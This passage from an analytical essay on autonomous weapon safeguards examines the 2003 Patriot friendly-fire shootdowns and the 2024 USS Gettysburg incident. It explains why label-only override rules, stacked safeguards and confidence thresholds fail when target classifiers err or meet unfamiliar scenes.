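A wider view of the surrounding airspace seems more likely to have helped, because it did not depend on the Tornado's transponder. The battery could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links. The RAF board thought a wider picture would probably have led the Patriot crew to see ZG710 as a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed. It suspected that this isolation had also made it harder for the battery to receive the Mode 1 codes, so the lack of communications equipment may have weakened two of the safeguards.

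Waiting would probably also have prevented the shootdown. The RAF board judged that if the Patriot crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The misclassification arose from one part of the descent, and the crew fired during that part. But the Army had taught its Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had trained them on generic threats rather than on Iraqi ones or on spotting false alarms.

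The RAF board criticised both the classifier's criteria and the rules that relied on them. The criteria were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the board thought they should have been "much tauter", based on the known threat from Iraq. Tighter criteria might miss a missile that nobody knew Iraq had, but a battery under a flight path full of friendly jets had good reason to accept some of that risk.

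The crew had followed the rules of engagement. The RAF board concluded that the rules were "not robust enough" to prevent a friendly aircraft from being labelled an anti-radiation missile and then attacked in self-defence. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said that the rules could not protect a friendly aircraft that lacked a functioning IFF. In effect, the rules did not require the crew to look for evidence beyond the missile label and the lack of an IFF reply before firing, and the public summary does not set out a rule that would have.

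### The F/A-18 on 2 April

Eleven days later, Patriot missiles shot down an F/A-18C returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy. His aircraft had been misclassified, this time as a tactical ballistic missile.

The public knows much less about this case. Operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook White's jet for an incoming Iraqi missile, according to the military investigation described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Their agreement would have been strong confirmation if each site had identified the jet independently, but public information doesn't establish whether they did or whether one site passed an error to the others.

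The crews also behaved differently than in the Tornado shootdown. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the investigation found violations of standard launch procedures. The military's public summary did not say which procedures were violated or why the batteries misidentified the jet. Following the procedures might have saved White, or they might have allowed the attack anyway. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, an investigation for a Dallas television station, asked whether chronic problems with the newly upgraded Patriot had contributed. The Defense Science Board later warned that data on the war's friendly-fire incidents were often insufficient to determine the exact causes.

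The Tornado shootdown is therefore the better documented case for studying override rules. The F/A-18 shootdown shows that more than one set of criteria was too broad, because a jet also met the conditions for a second class of missile, with a different flight profile and separate permission to fire.

### Nine missiles and two aircraft

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Those two are the 18% that Hawley reports and that the Army considered unacceptable. Because the sample is small, a standard statistical method shows that this result is consistent with a long-run share of wrong attacks anywhere from about 2% to about 52%.

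Of the ten objects that Patriot units attacked as ballistic missiles, nine were ballistic missiles. The only object they attacked as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. The self-defence permission therefore produced only one engagement, which was a mistake, and the nine successes are little evidence of how well the anti-radiation criteria worked. The permission may still have been worth having, because the batteries could not know in advance that no anti-radiation missile would come.

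Patriot's errors were rare relative to the volume of air traffic. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,500. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1 (41,000 sorties divided by nine missile engagements is nearer 4,600). With some 60 Patriot units in the theatre, it estimated that there were millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very low failure rate could produce a shootdown.

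Overall, the Defense Science Board still called Patriot's missile defence in Iraq "a substantial success". Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or loss of life. The Board counted eight of the interceptions as successes, based on observations from other sensors, and the ninth as a probable success. It acknowledged that the missiles were relatively slow and, unlike Iraq's Scuds in 1991, did not break up in flight. But it thought they were somewhat demanding targets, because their range was short and the coalition wanted to hit them high up in case they carried chemical warheads.

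It's fair to weigh this against the loss of the two jets. The fast, largely automatic procedure that left the Tornado so little chance was also how Patriot dealt with real missiles, and a rule that slowed every launch might have let one of the nine through. A rule that demanded more evidence only for anti-radiation missiles would not have carried that risk in this war, though nobody could have been sure of that beforehand.

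The Defense Science Board listed three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly". Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar planes did not reliably share tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software were poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. In a third incident, a US aircraft misidentified a Patriot battery as an enemy missile site and fired on it.

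### Warnings from earlier tests

Hawley led a project that began in 2004, when the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre wanted to know how Patriot had got into a position where such incidents were almost inevitable. The project's staff read the boards of inquiry's reports, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. They found that operational tests before the war had already shown that Patriot's automated engagement logic could misclassify tracks, so the incidents should not have surprised the Army.

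Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and neither operator training nor crew procedures covered it. The Army was relying on operators to compensate for the classification errors, but no test had checked whether they could, and many did not know the fault existed. Hawley adds that Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991 encouraged its users to keep believing that it would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

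The poor performance of Mode 4 was also familiar. The Defense Science Board said the problem had appeared in many training exercises, and it was "puzzled" that a lasting fix had never gained enough support. So both the criteria that produced the missile labels and the signal that could have cleared a friendly jet had known weaknesses before the war, and both weaknesses were present in the Tornado shootdown.

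### What the Army and the RAF changed

The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that every kind of IFF failure triggers a cockpit warning. Either measure could have alerted ZG710's crew to an IFF problem, and a procedure existed for crews who knew their IFF had failed. But the RAF board had found the instructions on flying without IFF misleading, so a warning alone might not have been enough. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

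The US Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, improving the shared air picture, giving operators more control over what a battery does, and adding protections such as safe return corridors for aircraft. A battery can check a track's position against a corridor without a transponder reply, but this works only if the aircraft stays in the corridor and the battery has the corridor's location.

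The Army produced new Patriot software, Post-Deployment Build 6, to address many of the problems from Iraq. It also tried moving the decision to fire from the battery, where two people in a van had conducted engagements in 2003, to a Fire Coordination Center in the battalion's command post. The center was modelled loosely on the room from which an Aegis cruiser's crew fight. If the change worked, people with a wider air picture would decide whether to fire, but they would have to decide quickly enough to stop a ballistic missile.

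Hawley's group evaluated the human side of an operational test in 2006. He reports that friendly-fire errors like those in Iraq were "still all-too-frequent", as were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks, wrongly joined tracks, and lost network connections.

It is unclear how much of this the software caused. The test crews had not reached their training goals, and Hawley's group had warned beforehand that poorly trained crews would undermine the results. A better prepared unit might have done better with the same build. But the Army's evaluators concluded that the new build required more of operators than the current training standard prepared them for, so the problem was not limited to the test crews. Hawley writes that the request to release the software to units mostly ignored these problems.

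He did expect improvements, including better crew training and changes to how the Army ran its tests. His review ends in 2007, with further software builds still to come, so it can't show whether these improvements worked. The Defense Science Board had also placed some hope in MEADS, a planned successor with all-round radar coverage and closer links to other air defence systems, but the Pentagon decided in 2011 not to buy it.

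### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Aegis was involved in a similar error two decades later, in which a person decided to fire. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg launched two missiles at F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One destroyed a jet after its two crew had ejected, and the other passed one or two plane lengths behind a second jet. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

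Houthi forces in Yemen had just attacked the carrier group with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook the first jet for another cruise missile. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the Navy investigation found that the ship's IFF had been failing intermittently. Sometimes the display showed old IFF data, and sometimes the IFF data did not match tracks from the network that combines radar data from several ships. Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had also gone down repeatedly. The Tornado's fault was in the aircraft, while much of the trouble here was in the ship's equipment, but in both cases the operators lacked a dependable friendly signal and didn't know why.

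The sailors on duty were unaware of the IFF problem. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the shift changed while the jets were on their way back, and the new operators saw them as unknown contacts. People on the Gettysburg also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. At the same time, the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar.

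Even so, the crew should have recognised from "multiple data points" that these were friendly aircraft. The investigation found the captain's decision to fire wrong given everything available to him, and called it "neither responsible nor prudent". The Gettysburg is a weaker example of a rule failing than the Tornado, because the Patriot crew complied with their rules of engagement, whereas key people on the Gettysburg did not carry out steps that would have prevented the launch. The procedures might have worked if they had.

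Attempts to stop the firing also worked poorly. Someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", and the carrier group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the crew had identified a cruise missile. Yet Air Force Times reports that the watch officer responsible gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes. The two launches had come about a minute apart. TWZ reports that people on the ship ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

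In public the Navy stressed the human causes. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser Gettysburg and a lack of cohesion in the group. There is good evidence for this, as the Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. But the short official summary leaves out the deficient equipment that the investigation itself described. An official told Task & Purpose that the ship had deficiencies in its IFF and in the system that reports where friendly units are.

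A senior Navy officer told reporters that the Gettysburg's problem with connecting IFF to the rest of Aegis existed "across the board". By the time the investigation came out in December 2025, the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and started 15 training initiatives, but it was still working through the software fixes.

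## Why a rule passes an error in its own input

Patriot's rules let the crew fire on ZG710 in self-defence because the software had labelled it an anti-radiation missile. The ethical governor would likewise permit an attack on the mislabelled mourners, because its rules also rely on the label they are given.

1. A fixed rule gives the same answer whenever its inputs are the same.
2. A label-only rule has just one input about the target, which is the class the classifier assigned to it.
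3. A misidentified object has the same label as a real target, since that is what misidentification means.

The rule therefore either passes both objects or blocks both. Better drafting doesn't help, and neither does making the rule a hard constraint, since a hard constraint only determines what happens once the rule's condition is true.

A change the US Army later made to Patriot's procedures has this limit. The journalist Kelsey Atherton reports in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* that by 2020 crews could engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, "to reduce the risk of fratricide". They could engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in either mode, and typically used the automatic one. The change protects a friendly jet that the software recognises as an aircraft. But the software had labelled both jets lost in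 2003 as missiles, so this rule would have left them among the targets that crews usually engage automatically.

Label-only rules can still be useful. An order never to fire at anything labelled an anti-radiation missile would have saved the Tornado, but it would also have let real anti-radiation missiles through. Such an order can be sensible when one label is much less reliable than the others.

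A rule needs an input that differs between the wrong attack and the right one if it is to stop the first and still allow the second. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for the think tank CNAS, describes such a rule in the C-RAM, a US system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds fired at bases. The system creates a "Do Not Engage Sector" around each friendly aircraft. If the software mistook a friendly helicopter for a mortar round, the sector could still block the shot, because the rule depends on where friendly aircraft are and not on how the software classifies the target. The rule would fail if the system had also lost track of the helicopter.

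### Counting the wrong attacks

The same argument can be written as a formula:

wrong attacks = *N* × *f* × *p*

Here *N* is the number of protected objects the weapon meets, counting friendly forces as well as civilians. The classifier's false-positive rate is *f*, and *p* is the chance that the override rules pass a protected object that the classifier has labelled a target. The result is an average over many missions and does not predict the outcome of any single one.

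*N* is the number of encounters, so a jet that flies past ten batteries adds ten to *N*. Scharre imagines officials who hear that a weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a friend and conclude that it is fairly safe. With two million encounters, that rate would mean 200 such attacks.

The false-positive rate depends on the setting as well as the classifier. An anti-vehicle mine has a very low rate on a road that only tanks use and a very high one on a road to a market, although the mine is the same.

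The pass chance, *p*, is the easiest to misread, because it covers only objects that the classifier has already got wrong. Suppose a tester shows a weapon 1,000 ambulances, the classifier labels them all correctly, and the rule against attacking ambulances blocks all 1,000 attacks. This result doesn't measure *p*, because the classifier made no errors. When the classifier labels an ambulance as an armoured vehicle, the rule's condition is false, and *p* could still be 1.

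In practice *p* is often close to 1, even when some of the rules read more than the label. People send a weapon where they expect the enemy and draw its boundary around that area, so most of what it misidentifies will be inside the boundary. Rules about collateral damage apply to what is near the target, not the target itself. A list of protected buildings does not cover a family in a car. A rule lowers *p* only if it reads something that is usually different for the objects the classifier gets wrong, so designers have to know roughly which objects those are.

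### One hostile object among 4,000 friendly ones

The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects in Iraq in 2003 at 4,000 to one. Suppose a weapon meets that mix, with a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a 99% chance of detecting the real target. These error rates are invented for illustration.

The classifier will label about 4 of the 4,000 friendly objects as targets (4,000 × 0.001), and it has a 99% chance of correctly labeling the one hostile object. On average, about 20% of the attacks it proposes are therefore correct (0.99 out of 4.99). The table shows how different override rules change that share, assuming none of them blocks a real target.

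| Override rule | Wrong attacks | Correct attacks | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 0.99 | 20% |
| Reads only the label | 4 | 0.99 | 20% |
| Stops 10% of the errors | 3.6 | 0.99 | 22% |
| Stops 90% of the errors | 0.4 | 0.99 | 71% |

Even the rule that stops nine errors in ten leaves more than a quarter of the attacks wrong. For 90% of attacks to be correct, the rules would have to stop about 97% of the errors, or the classifier's false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 36,000.

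Better detection barely raises the share of attacks that are correct. If the classifier never missed a real target, the share would still be 20%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes the same pattern in software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring how rare the real thing is. Axelsson assumed that 2 in every 100,000 log entries came from an intruder. With perfect detection, the software would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Cutting detection to 70% lowered that share only to 58%, so the false alarm rate mattered far more. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), Erbacher, of the US Army Research Laboratory, complained that the field still lacked a clear understanding of what a low false alarm rate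 entails.

Patriot's record is better than the example. At 0.1%, the software would have mislabelled 41 aircraft in 41,000 sorties, but Patriot units shot down two. Either the software mislabelled far fewer aircraft than in the example, or crews and rules stopped most of the resulting attacks. The number of shootdowns gives only *f* × *p*, and the Army has published no count of mislabelled aircraft that would separate the two. Such a count would show how much the classifier and the safeguards each did to limit shootdowns.

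### Safeguards that fail together

Designers often defend a weapon by pointing to several layers of protection. Suppose each of three rules fails for 1 in 100 protected objects. If the failures were independent, all three would fail for 1 object in a million. But if the same classifier errors cause every failure, all three rules fail for the same 1 in 100 objects, and the second and third add no protection.

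*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) defines a common-cause failure in digital control systems as two or more components failing together because of a shared cause and a "coupling mechanism" that exposes them to it. In an override layer, the shared cause might be a wrong label, and the coupling mechanism is that several rules read that label.

Most real safeguards are neither fully independent nor fully dependent. A handbook from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a simple model for the cases in between. It uses a number called beta, the share of a component's failures whose cause disables the whole group. If each safeguard fails with probability *Q*, and there are *n* of them, the chance that all of them fail is roughly

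((1 − β) × *Q*)ⁿ + β × *Q*

The left-hand part covers separate failures that happen to coincide, and the right-hand part covers the shared cause. With *Q* at 1 in 100 and beta at an invented 10%, two safeguards fail together about 1 time in 925, compared with 1 in 10,000 if they were independent. A third safeguard reduces this only to about 1 in 1,000, and it stays there however many more the designers add, because the shared cause makes them all fail.

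NRC's *Issue 145* compares risk studies of five American nuclear power stations with and without common-cause failures. Removing these failures from the calculation cut the estimated frequency of core damage by 12% at one station and 59% at another, with an average of about a third. Using different equipment doesn't always prevent these failures. According to the NRC's handbook, pumps driven by electric motors and pumps driven by steam turbines both failed at the Sequoyah plant in 1998 because of the packing in the pumps.

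Trained models can share weaknesses too, even if different companies build them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while random choices would have matched only a third of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when their makers and architectures differed. Exam questions differ greatly from radar tracks, so the 60% figure doesn't carry over to weapons. But a designer who adds another model as a safeguard should measure how often the two make the same mistake, rather than assume their errors are independent.

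The three failures behind the Tornado shootdown seem to have been linked, although Scharre describes them as failures of "separate, independent systems": the target identification, the IFF and the human operator. The broken transponder made the wrong label more likely, and the wrong label made the crew more likely to fire. Multiplying three separate failure rates before the war would therefore have underestimated the risk of all three failing together.

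Scharre's account of the F/A-18 shootdown contains a clearer case. It draws partly on correspondence with Hawley and differs from the Washington Post's account, in which operators mistook the jet itself for a missile. According to Scharre, the screen showed a ballistic missile where there was no object, probably because of electromagnetic interference. After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot batteries were on standby to prevent automatic launches. The operator brought the battery to "ready" because of the supposed missile, apparently without realising that it was set to fire automatically, and it fired. The interceptor may then have locked on to White's jet because it was nearby. If this is right, the false track both gave the battery a target and led the operator to remove the standby safeguard.

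### One error in many weapons

Errors in separate weapons can also have a common cause. Scharre's main argument is that an autonomous weapon can repeat a mistake before anyone intervenes, and that other weapons running the same software can repeat it too. He gives the example of four radar-attacking weapons with the same fault, which makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

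The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. It has little time to find a wrong target, and the crew can stop firing HARMs after the first mistake. The Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to find a wrong target. Each Harpy can still destroy only one object, but the operators may be unable to recall those already in the air. Scharre then imagines a reusable drone with several missiles. A person who approves each target can stop after one bad strike, but without that approval the drone can keep attacking wrong targets until it runs out of missiles.

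The fault is equally common in all four weapons, but the damage it can do before someone stops it differs greatly. Scharre calls this the weapon's damage potential. It depends on the size of the warhead, the number of shots, the range, the speed of attack and the time until a person can intervene. An army also has to add up the damage potential of every weapon of that type in use, since they all have the same software. Human error is different, he argues, because people are idiosyncratic, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake in the same way.

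Identical software makes faults occur together without changing the average number of wrong attacks. Suppose there are 100 weapons, each with a 1% chance of having a hidden fault. If the faults are independent, there will usually be about one faulty weapon. If all 100 run the same software, there is a 99% chance that none has the fault and a 1% chance that they all do. The average is one faulty weapon either way. Scharre worries that this 1% chance could outweigh the benefit of an error rate lower than people's. An army can recover from losing one jet much more easily than from losing dozens in an afternoon.

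Errors also fall repeatedly on the same victims. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) makes this point about banks and employers that share one model. If one of them wrongly rejects an applicant, the others are likely to do the same. Similarly, a friendly jet whose flight path fits one battery's criteria for a missile would fit them at every other battery with the same software. The override rules are software too, so any gap in them exists in every copy.

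Two things weaken the argument somewhat. Human crews with the same training and displays are less varied than Scharre suggests, and a crew trained to trust the system, as Patriot crews were, repeats the software's mistakes.

The other reason is that a single shared system may be easier to repair. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, defend the use of one hiring algorithm across many firms against most of the usual objections. One advantage is that unfair results come from a single ranking, so people can find and remove the cause more easily than when many algorithms interact. An army could similarly correct a fault in every weapon with one update. But someone has to notice the fault first, and the correction can't help people already killed by mistake, whereas a rejected applicant can apply again. Patriot's record is also discouraging, since tests had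 revealed its classification errors before the war and similar errors were still common in 2006.

Scharre argues that a fleet could fail in this way, but he offers no case of it happening. People were able to intervene after both Patriot shootdowns. He thinks the conditions behind the F/A-18's loss were so unusual that they probably wouldn't have recurred, but those behind the Tornado's loss could well have recurred, given enough aircraft. Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. That makes repeated shootdowns plausible for a version of Patriot that nobody could stop, but it doesn't show how many aircraft would have been lost.

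### Would more rules or stricter rules solve the problem?

If one rule lets an error through, adding others helps when they use new information that isn't wrong in the same cases as the old. Ten more rules about the label would not change the number of wrong attacks, but one good rule about position might reduce it substantially.

Making the existing rules stricter can cause them to block real targets, a possibility the earlier table left out. The next table includes it and covers 100 repetitions of the same encounter, with a total of 400,000 friendly objects and 100 real missiles. The figures for the rules are again invented.

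| Change to the rules | Wrong attacks | Real missiles engaged | Real missiles missed | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 400 | 99 | 1 | 20% |
| Block half of everything labelled "missile", at random | 200 | 50 | 50 | 20% |
| Demand a closer match to a missile | 40 | 69 | 31 | 63% |
| Add a reliable friendly signal | 40 | 98 | 2 | 71% |
| Never fire | 0 | 0 | 100 | None |

Randomly blocking half of all attacks halves both the wrong and the correct ones. Requiring a closer match works much better, because friendly aircraft resemble missiles less closely than missiles do. It prevents 360 wrong attacks and lets through 30 more missiles, or one missile for every 12 wrong attacks prevented. A commander might accept that exchange beneath a busy flight path but refuse it when protecting a crowded base from chemical warheads. Using the friendly signal prevents just as many wrong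 attacks and lets through only one more missile, because it adds a new kind of information instead of requiring more of the same kind.

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in systems that flag people when enough of their attributes match. As the required number of matches rises, false positives fall very quickly, but the system also starts to miss the people it is looking for. With an extreme requirement, nearly every flag would be correct, but the system would flag hardly anyone. The paper calls this limit "primarily of theoretical interest". A weapon with a similarly extreme requirement would almost never fire, so it would also have little practical use.

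How much a missed threat matters depends on what the weapon is defending. Scharre notes that more than 30 countries have air and missile defences that can fire under human supervision without waiting for approval, because a large salvo could overwhelm human operators. In those systems, a rule that delays every shot could be disastrous. He sees much less need for speed against people on foot, since approving a shot takes little time compared with how long an attacker takes to run the distance.

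An uncrewed vehicle can also wait. Atherton cites a 2019 report for the Center for Naval Analyses by Larry Lewis, who recommends "tactical patience", in which the machine holds fire or moves closer until it has better evidence. If the threat turns out to be real, the military loses a machine. Strict rules seem clearly worth their drawbacks for weapons like this in most situations. Waiting would have been riskier for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because they believed it was a missile coming at them.

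The figures in the table also hold only if the enemy does nothing in response. Scharre warns of "behavioral hacking", in which an opponent studies a system's predictable behaviour and exploits it. If a weapon always holds fire near a certain kind of building or signal, an enemy who learns this has a reason to stay near the building or copy the signal. The share of real threats that a rule misses could then rise well above what testers measured.

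Finally, people can write rules only for situations they think of. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the International Date Line. Scharre points out that the aircraft's designers all knew the line existed, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there. Extra safeguards can also fail in unexpected ways. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, an automatic safety valve opened to relieve pressure, as designed, and then stuck open. A third of the water in the reactor core escaped through it.

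A short list of firing rules is far simpler than a fighter or a reactor, so designers can check it much more thoroughly. They can confirm that the rules work as written, but they may still have left something out. The standby order that followed the Tornado's loss was a reasonable response to a battery that had fired too readily at an aircraft. If Scharre's account is correct, the order didn't cover the case of an operator lifting it because of a nonexistent missile.

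## Confidence thresholds and scenes the classifier was not trained on

A rule applies in the same way to a mistaken label as to a correct one, but a trained model also outputs a confidence score, which might be lower for mistakes. The ethical governor's first check allows the weapon to fire only if this score, λ, is at least the threshold, τ.

A confidence threshold can't stop a mistake that scores as high as the mislabelled mourners did. Mistakes often score lower than correct identifications when the objects and scenes resemble the training data, but this is much less reliable for unfamiliar objects and scenes, which weapons tend to encounter in war.

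### How a model produces a confidence score

An image classifier turns a picture into a long list of numbers called features. Its last layer combines the features into one raw score for each class on its list. A function called softmax then converts the raw scores into shares that add up to 1. For a model with three classes and raw scores *a*, *b* and *c*, the first class gets

e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b* + e^*c*)

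The class with the largest share becomes the label, and that share is usually the confidence score.

Suppose the classes are rocket launcher, lorry and bus. A clear picture of a launcher produces raw scores of 16, 12 and 11, and softmax gives "rocket launcher" a share of 0.98. Then the camera sees a combine harvester, which is not on the list. No class matches well, and the raw scores are only 6, 2 and 1. Softmax still gives "rocket launcher" 0.98, because every raw score is lower by 10 and the shares depend only on the differences between the scores. The share therefore measures how far the best class is ahead of the others on the list, not how well the object fits any of them.

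A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so about 95% of the answers it scores at 0.95 are correct. To measure this, testers sort the model's answers into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with the share of its answers that are correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If the scores in a bin average 0.95 but only 60% of the answers are correct, the gap for that bin is 0.35.

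A well-calibrated classifier is not necessarily useful. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that a model could be perfectly calibrated by giving every input the base rate. If 5% of objects are hostile, a model that scores every object 0.05 is calibrated but can't distinguish hostile objects from the rest.

Calibration also depends on the mix of objects. If testers calibrate a model on a set that is half hostile, and the weapon then meets a mix that is 5% hostile, only about half of the objects it scores 0.95 will be hostile, even if nothing else has changed.

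Testers also have to decide what counts as correct. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) studies infrared drone images in which a person fills less than 0.1% of the picture. The usual test counts a detection as correct if the box the model draws overlaps enough with the true one. A box 4 pixels wide and 12 high fails if it is off by two pixels sideways and one vertically, even though the model has found the person. Training a model to match its confidence to this test left it worse calibrated than no calibration training. A manufacturer's claim that a weapon's scores are calibrated therefore means little unless the manufacturer also states how it defined "correct".

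### Raising the threshold

This table uses invented numbers to show what happens as the confidence threshold τ rises when the system works as intended. The weapon encounters 10,000 objects, of which 500 are hostile, and its scores are calibrated for that mix.

| Threshold τ | Hostile objects attacked | Hostile objects missed | Non-hostile objects attacked | Share of attacks that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
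| 0.50 | 450 | 50 | 190 | 30% |
| 0.80 | 250 | 250 | 18 | 7% |
| 0.95 | 170 | 330 | 3 | 2% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 400 | 1 | 1% |

Raising the confidence threshold τ from 0.50 to 0.80 prevents 172 wrong attacks but causes the weapon to miss 200 more real targets. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 prevents only two more wrong attacks and causes the weapon to miss another 70 real targets. As with any stricter rule, the best setting depends on how much harm a missed target can do.

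With scores like these, the threshold is a good rule because it removes nearly all the wrong attacks, which no label-only rule could do without also banning attacks on real targets. But the table is valid only for the conditions in which the scores were measured. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) warns that a detector's calibration often breaks when it moves to a new setting. Wrong detections may then score high enough to pass the threshold, while correct ones may score too low. The size of the error can also differ between classes, so a single correction to τ may not fix it.

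### New scenes and new angles

Radar researchers have measured this problem for longer than most. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from echoes collected as an aircraft or satellite moves, and it works at night and through cloud. MSTAR, a set of radar images released by US agencies in the 1990s, has been the standard test for recognising vehicles in such pictures. It covers ten military vehicles, and models now score about 99% on it.

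That figure is mainly of historical interest. MSTAR's vehicles mostly stood on the same grass, and researchers showed as early as 2004 that software could score well by recognising the ground around them. Shaya (2026) repeated the test with a modern network in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanking out the middle of every picture, including the vehicle, and leaving only a 16-pixel frame of background. The network still identified the right vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

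*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), from China's National University of Defense Technology, provides a harder test, using airborne radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene and at four downward viewing angles. When the training and test images came from the same mix of conditions, the best model was right 96.4% of the time. When the models were trained on sandstone and bare soil and tested in a city, a factory and woodland, that same model was right 19.5% of the time, and none of the ten models did better than 33.6%.

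Some changes did less damage. The best model still scored 89% with a different radar band and 85% with a different polarisation. Changing the viewing angle mattered much more. The most robust model, trained at 15 degrees, scored 63% at 30 degrees and 21% at 60 degrees. Commanders therefore need to know which conditions a classifier was tested in, not only whether it was tested in new ones.

Shaya's experiments on the same data help explain why accuracy collapsed in new scenes. His network reached 97% on new images of its training scenes, so a shortage of training data can't be the main cause. In new scenes it scored 22.8%, and hiding the background raised this to 30.8%. The ground around the vehicle had been a useful clue in the training scenes but was misleading in the new ones. A model pretrained on 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more than one pretrained on ordinary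 photographs.

These tests have 40 classes, and confusing one family car with another would not matter to a weapon that only attacks tanks. Separating tanks from everything else may well be easier. The results still cast doubt on any threshold set from a test score, because no one could have predicted the 20% from the 96%.

Infrared detectors on drones show a milder version of this problem. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) from the Dutch research organisation TNO trained a vehicle detector on three infrared datasets and tested it on two it had not been trained on. They measured its performance by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when the detector finds more vehicles, makes fewer false detections and draws the boxes more accurately.

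| Test images | No local training images | Synthetic local infrared added | Real local infrared added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar to the training data | 50.8 | 60.1 | 67.5 |
| Filmed from much lower, at 5 to 20 metres | 25.6 | 40.6 | 52.3 |

The detector scored 63.3 on the datasets it had trained on. Synthetic infrared images, which software made from colour photographs of the new place, recovered a fair part of the score it lost there. Real infrared images from the new place worked best. An army can therefore fix much of the problem if it can first collect and label local images, though that is hard over enemy territory in the first week of a war.

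The background also affects infrared detection. Zhang and Su note that warm pavement and heat left by vehicles can closely resemble a pedestrian at low resolution. When they moved the same target onto a different background, the detector's confidence changed.

### When confidence stays high

A fall in accuracy would do little harm if confidence fell with it, because the threshold would then block the extra errors. Lehmann and colleagues tested whether it does by having 16 pretrained image models classify aerial and satellite pictures by the kind of place shown. They tested the models first on clean pictures, then on pictures with simulated cloud, sensor noise or blur at five levels of severity.

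On clean pictures, the models were right 84% of the time on average, and their calibration error was below 0.04. At the middle level of cloud, accuracy fell to 34%. At the highest level, with cloud over the whole picture, it fell to 15%, and calibration errors ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. Models should be less confident when they can barely see the scene, but their scores stayed high, and almost every model became overconfident. Blur was much less harmful.

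Lehmann and colleagues also tested a rule similar to the threshold rule, in which each model gave no answer in the 10% of cases where its confidence was lowest. This improved accuracy on clean pictures, but the benefit disappeared as the damage increased, because the mistakes were no longer concentrated among the low scores. For a few models, the remaining answers were slightly less accurate than the full set.

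They also tried standard repairs. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one number, chosen on clean pictures, to make the shares less extreme. With it, models pretrained on satellite or aerial images still had a calibration error of 0.40 under moderate cloud. Averaging several models helped a little. A different kind of final layer roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean pictures.

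The pictures showed places rather than targets, the cloud was artificial, and the researchers retrained only the last layer of each model. A weapon's classifier could behave better, but a designer who relies on a threshold would need evidence of that from bad conditions as well as good ones.

### Objects that are not on the list

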